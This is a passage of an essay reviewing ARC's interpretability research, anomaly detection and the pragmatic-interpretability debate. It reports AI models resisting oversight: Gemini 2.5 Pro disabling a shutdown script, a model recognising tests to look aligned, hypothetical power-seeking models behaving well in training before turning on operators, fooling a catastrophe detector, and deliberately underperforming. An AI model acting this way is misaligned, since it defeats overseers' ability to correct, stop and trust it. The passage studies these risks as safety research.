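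But strictness can't fully explain the failure, because ARC couldn't say what most of the sixteen neurons do, which would be a gap by almost any standard. There are also good reasons to want a demanding test. The overview of IPAM's workshop *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026) warns that even an untrained model can produce visually compelling explanations. A numerical test that uses noisy copies of a network would be much harder to pass with an explanation that only looks convincing.

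The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. In the max-of-K transformer, the two matrices that handle the vocabulary alone have more than 4,000 weights. In the networks that combine permutations, a single circuit can use 25 neurons with 360 numbers each, but the task is so symmetrical that compact proofs still gave strong guarantees for nearly half of those networks. The task involving the second-largest number has much less symmetry to exploit, because the recurrent network handles early and late numbers differently and its inputs can take any value. The limit between 32 and 432 weights therefore applies to one kind of network and to ARC's standard, and a more regular network could be much larger and still easier to explain.

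This also weakens ARC's claim that understanding the AlgZoo networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models. ARC reasons that language models can easily do the same tasks, but a large model might find the second-largest number by a tidier method than a network with only sixteen neurons. It would still be surprising if language models as a whole were easier to explain, since most of what they do has no symmetry as convenient as that of permutations.

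The result bears more directly on ARC's own plan. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes the hypothesis that machine learning systems are more complex than other computations but not different in kind. That a trained network with only 432 weights hasn't been fully explained suggests that size isn't the only obstacle. Christiano's riskier bet is that explanations won't be much harder to find than the networks themselves. Gradient descent found this network, but several people have since worked on the explanation without finishing it. However, they worked mostly by hand, and the bet is about an automated search.

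## Would passing these tests give what interpretability is wanted for?

People worked out the existing explanations of the AlgZoo networks by hand, so people can read them. For large networks, ARC expects an algorithm to produce the explanations, and they may be as big and unreadable as the networks. Even if such an explanation got a perfect score, its usefulness would depend on what someone wants it for.

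### Understanding for people

In January 2026, ARC said its approach was "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Three months earlier, the published summary of a talk by Hilton had presented the matching sampling principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The two descriptions are compatible only if interpretability doesn't require a person to follow the result.

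ARC doesn't require that people understand its explanations because it believes that networks generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* supports this view by comparing AI systems to people. Drivers often can't explain a choice they have just made, because countless factors outside their awareness contributed to it. Fully explaining an AI system's reasoning is probably just as hopeless.

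A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, considers the more modest goal of being able to answer any single question about a model, given enough time, and thinks this is unattainable too. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. The commenter has also become less optimistic about heuristic arguments, which might avoid this problem, because researchers have found self-repair and negative heads in real networks. In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when someone disables an earlier part. Negative heads are attention heads that push against the answer other heads support. Both resemble the anti-curve detector that ARC would let a researcher ignore until somebody found one.

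Compact proofs have stayed closer to human understanding. In the studies of max-of-K, permutations and modular addition, researchers began with an account that people could follow and then turned it into a proof. But the score depends only on a proof's length and tightness, so a proof that nobody could follow would score just as well if it matched on both.

Other researchers want to judge explanations by what people can do with them. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes testing whether experts in a field can use an explanation to find a model's errors, and whether automated tools can then edit the model to fix them. The related *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) imagines a general practitioner who uses an AI system to help diagnose a patient. A good mechanistic estimate might show that the system is wrong for 3% of patients. Given some of the patient's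 details, it might also provide the error rate for similar patients. But the doctor would still have no reason they could check for this particular diagnosis.

### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

ARC mainly wants explanations for safety. One possible use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that a model produced for a different reason than usual. In an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Filan (2023) introduced it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

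ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. If the model predicts that they will show the diamond, it may expect the diamond to stay there, or it may expect someone to tamper with the cameras. The plan for telling these cases apart is as follows:

1. Collect many situations in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody could have tampered with them.
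2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts this. Because the data contain no tampering, the explanation should depend on the diamond really being there.
3. On a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction. If it doesn't, flag the prediction.

Neither formal test measures quite what this requires, because both evaluate claims about averages, and an explanation could get the average right without revealing which mechanism produced a particular output. The explanation must also have the right scope. "The model predicts whatever the cameras will show" fits all the trusted data, but it also fits cases of tampering, so it would never raise an alarm. An explanation that included the make of the vault would raise an alarm whenever someone installed a vault of a different make.

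Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler kind of anomaly detection on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The models were trained to make systematic errors when a certain name appears in the prompt, and the detectors used the models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from the training data. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before high-stakes use. This is only indirect evidence about ARC's plan, because the detectors looked for unusual activations and had no explanation to check them against.

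In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" well enough. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted data, so the method may flag this case along with real tampering. Others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen but expected them only in outlandish situations, while Matolcsi suspected that an unfamiliar drill might be enough to cause one.

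ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering leaving contradictions. A dishonest AI that carried out only half of its plan might tamper with one camera and not another, and the pictures would disagree. If an honest AI stopped halfway, the robber might get the diamond, but every camera would show the same empty vault. ARC could therefore use the model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and treat any contradiction as a sign of tampering.

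Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems:

- A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 subsets, too many to check one by one. Matolcsi worries less about this, since an efficient search might be enough.
- The AI could hire people to do the tampering. Half of the plan to hire them might simply fail, without producing any contradiction.
- An honest AI could fail the test. If a robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them all, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and the pictures disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.
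- ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, but Matolcsi never understood how this would work. Part of the reason an honest AI succeeds is that gravity is constant, and it isn't clear what the cameras would show without that fact.

A model that secretly seeks power is an even harder case. It might behave well during training because that helps it gain power later, and then turn on its operators for what is in a sense the same reason, once that has become the better way to gain power.

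ARC has also worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, which assumes that developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is any case where the two would give different answers, and the task is to detect these cases without waiting for the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that having the slow model helps much. For example, the slow model could be a chess program that searches every line of play to the end, and the fast one could be a neural network that usually picks the same moves. Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search, so it is unclear how anyone would explain why the two agree or notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

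Hilton replied that false alarms were among the objections that seemed most serious, and that Christiano still thought the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could overcome them. Hilton also considered these uses of explanations valuable as a proof of concept but open to revision. ARC has since given anomaly detection a lower priority. Writing for ARC in June 2026, Winer calls it optional and reports that nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer can't describe how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, written outside ARC, proposes concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress. Until researchers agree on a well-defined conjecture, nobody can say what score an explanation would need for anomaly detection.

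### Training against rare failures

ARC now concentrates on a second use, estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically and then training the model to lower that estimate. In ARC's basic scheme, a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output carefully, labels outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers search for the kinds of inputs on which catastrophes are most likely, while training the model to make them less likely on those inputs. Sampling can't guide the training if catastrophes are too rare to appear in a sample, but a mechanistic estimate could if it were accurate enough to show a fall in their probability from one in a billion to one in two billion.

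Training on an estimate also makes its omissions more dangerous. Suppose a model can fail in two independent ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation covers only one of them. The estimate is then about half the true probability, which is quite good for such a rare event. But training may remove only the failure that the explanation covers. The estimate then falls to zero while the true probability is still one in a million. ARC lists a related open problem it calls cherry-picking, in which the way someone finds an explanation might systematically bias the estimate.

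A compact proof wouldn't have this weakness, because a proved limit on failures covers every way of failing. But to show that a model fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs, a proof would have to guarantee an accuracy above 99.9999999%. The cubic proof for the max-of-K models leaves open the possibility that they fail on up to 4.7% of inputs.

Matolcsi's first objection to ARC's plan is that the probability of a failure may depend on facts about the world that aren't in the network. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the properties are independent, and that depends on the people who write the prompts. ARC's answer in Matolcsi's time, which it also gave for facts about tools and the internet, was that it needs only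 the information contained in the model. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but doubted that a model usually contains information about how often something will trigger its own misbehaviour. If it doesn't, the estimates wouldn't be much use for predicting ordinary failures.

Winer (2026) defends ARC's newer plan, which is to learn such facts from data but deduce the model's behaviour from its weights. Winer considers this safe because nobody has optimized nature to fool us, whereas training may have produced a model that does. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the average of x². We could average x² over 100 samples, or use the samples only to estimate the mean and then calculate the average of x² from the curve. If the true mean is 1, the second method has about a third less squared error. But the second method works because we already know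 the shape of the distribution. Two examples of each property in 10,000 prompts are too few to measure how the three properties are related, so ARC would need other knowledge about the prompts.

Some failures have triggers that nobody could include in a test distribution. Matolcsi repeated an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Any distribution of inputs that developers wrote in advance would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledged that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

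Matolcsi's greatest worry is that good estimates may be impossible even for fairly simple questions. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. ARC's usual reply was again that it only has to know as much as the model does, but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant in this case.

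Another problem is that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector may learn to fool it. Winer hopes to prevent this by adding every fact the model learns during training to the estimator's advice. If the model learned that a new refrigerant destroys the ozone layer, the estimator would take that into account even if no human knew it. The estimator would then need to understand the world about as well as the model does, which is far harder than matching sampling on random networks.

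### What should researchers aim for?

Many interpretability researchers no longer aim for complete explanations. In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes how his team turned from reverse engineering to work that it can test on today's models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on a safety problem.

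The statement's main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers identified a direction in its activations that corresponds to noticing a test. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%, so they learned something important without explaining most of the network.

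The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which resemble crosscoders but typically describe the activations in a single layer, is a warning for formal standards. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a limited number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower error meant in practice. The team learned much more from specific tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found this mostly false. Compact proofs are also scored on a trade-off, between length and tightness, and nobody has shown how good a score must be for an explanation to help with anything else.

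In a companion post, a Google DeepMind team describes interpretability as good at giving qualitative insight but poor at giving complete or precise explanations. The team therefore chooses uses that don't need a high-confidence explanation, such as finding out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Neither formal test would have helped here. The team also holds research on toy models to a higher standard, because the quirks of toy models may not carry over to advanced systems. That standard would apply to nearly every experiment with compact proofs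 and to all of ARC's work on AlgZoo.

In his reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing. It would make it easier to distinguish explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. It would also help people judge whether a safety method will keep working on future systems. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that a well-known circuit from 2022 contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team trains new, sparser models to get these smaller explanations.

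Gao favours stricter measurement, but admits that the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero. He proposes starting with weaker measures and gradually making them stricter. Compact proofs have the same difficulty. The coset explanation, for example, scored 0% on every permutation network.

Practical tasks can also mislead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, only research that wins on the chosen metric will survive, whether or not it improves understanding. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also suggests making understanding itself the task. In one such exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. This test has a known answer to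 check against, but there is none for the explanation of an ordinary network.

ARC has something in common with both sides. Its aims are ambitious, and it complains that others with similar aims have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. But it also says it cares more about applications such as estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake.

A comment under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton's 2024 overview, questions whether a theory of explanation quality would lead to better explanations. Surprise accounting may be useful for scoring an explanation that researchers already have, but that doesn't make it a basis for finding new ones. The commenter compares ARC to Stephen Wolfram, whose ideas about simple computer programs called cellular automata can be interesting without supporting the theory of all physics he hopes to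 build on them. The commenter wanted ARC to test its assumptions on real networks sooner. For example, ARC had not suggested what to treat as independent in an image network that recognizes the random texture of a cat's fur.

In its reply, ARC accepts part of this. It defends the search for a mathematical notion of explanation but concedes that it had focused too much on one version of the idea. It also mentions the max-of-K work as an early attempt to learn by applying the theory to small networks. ARC had argued that ordinary interpretability rarely beats simpler methods on practical tasks, but the commenter thought this was the wrong way to judge a young science, since by that measure Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used the theory of evolution to breed better crops.

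Later work supports both sides. Failed proofs about permutation networks helped researchers find flaws in their own explanation, but ARC's best explanations of trained networks still come from what it calls relatively traditional mechanistic interpretability.
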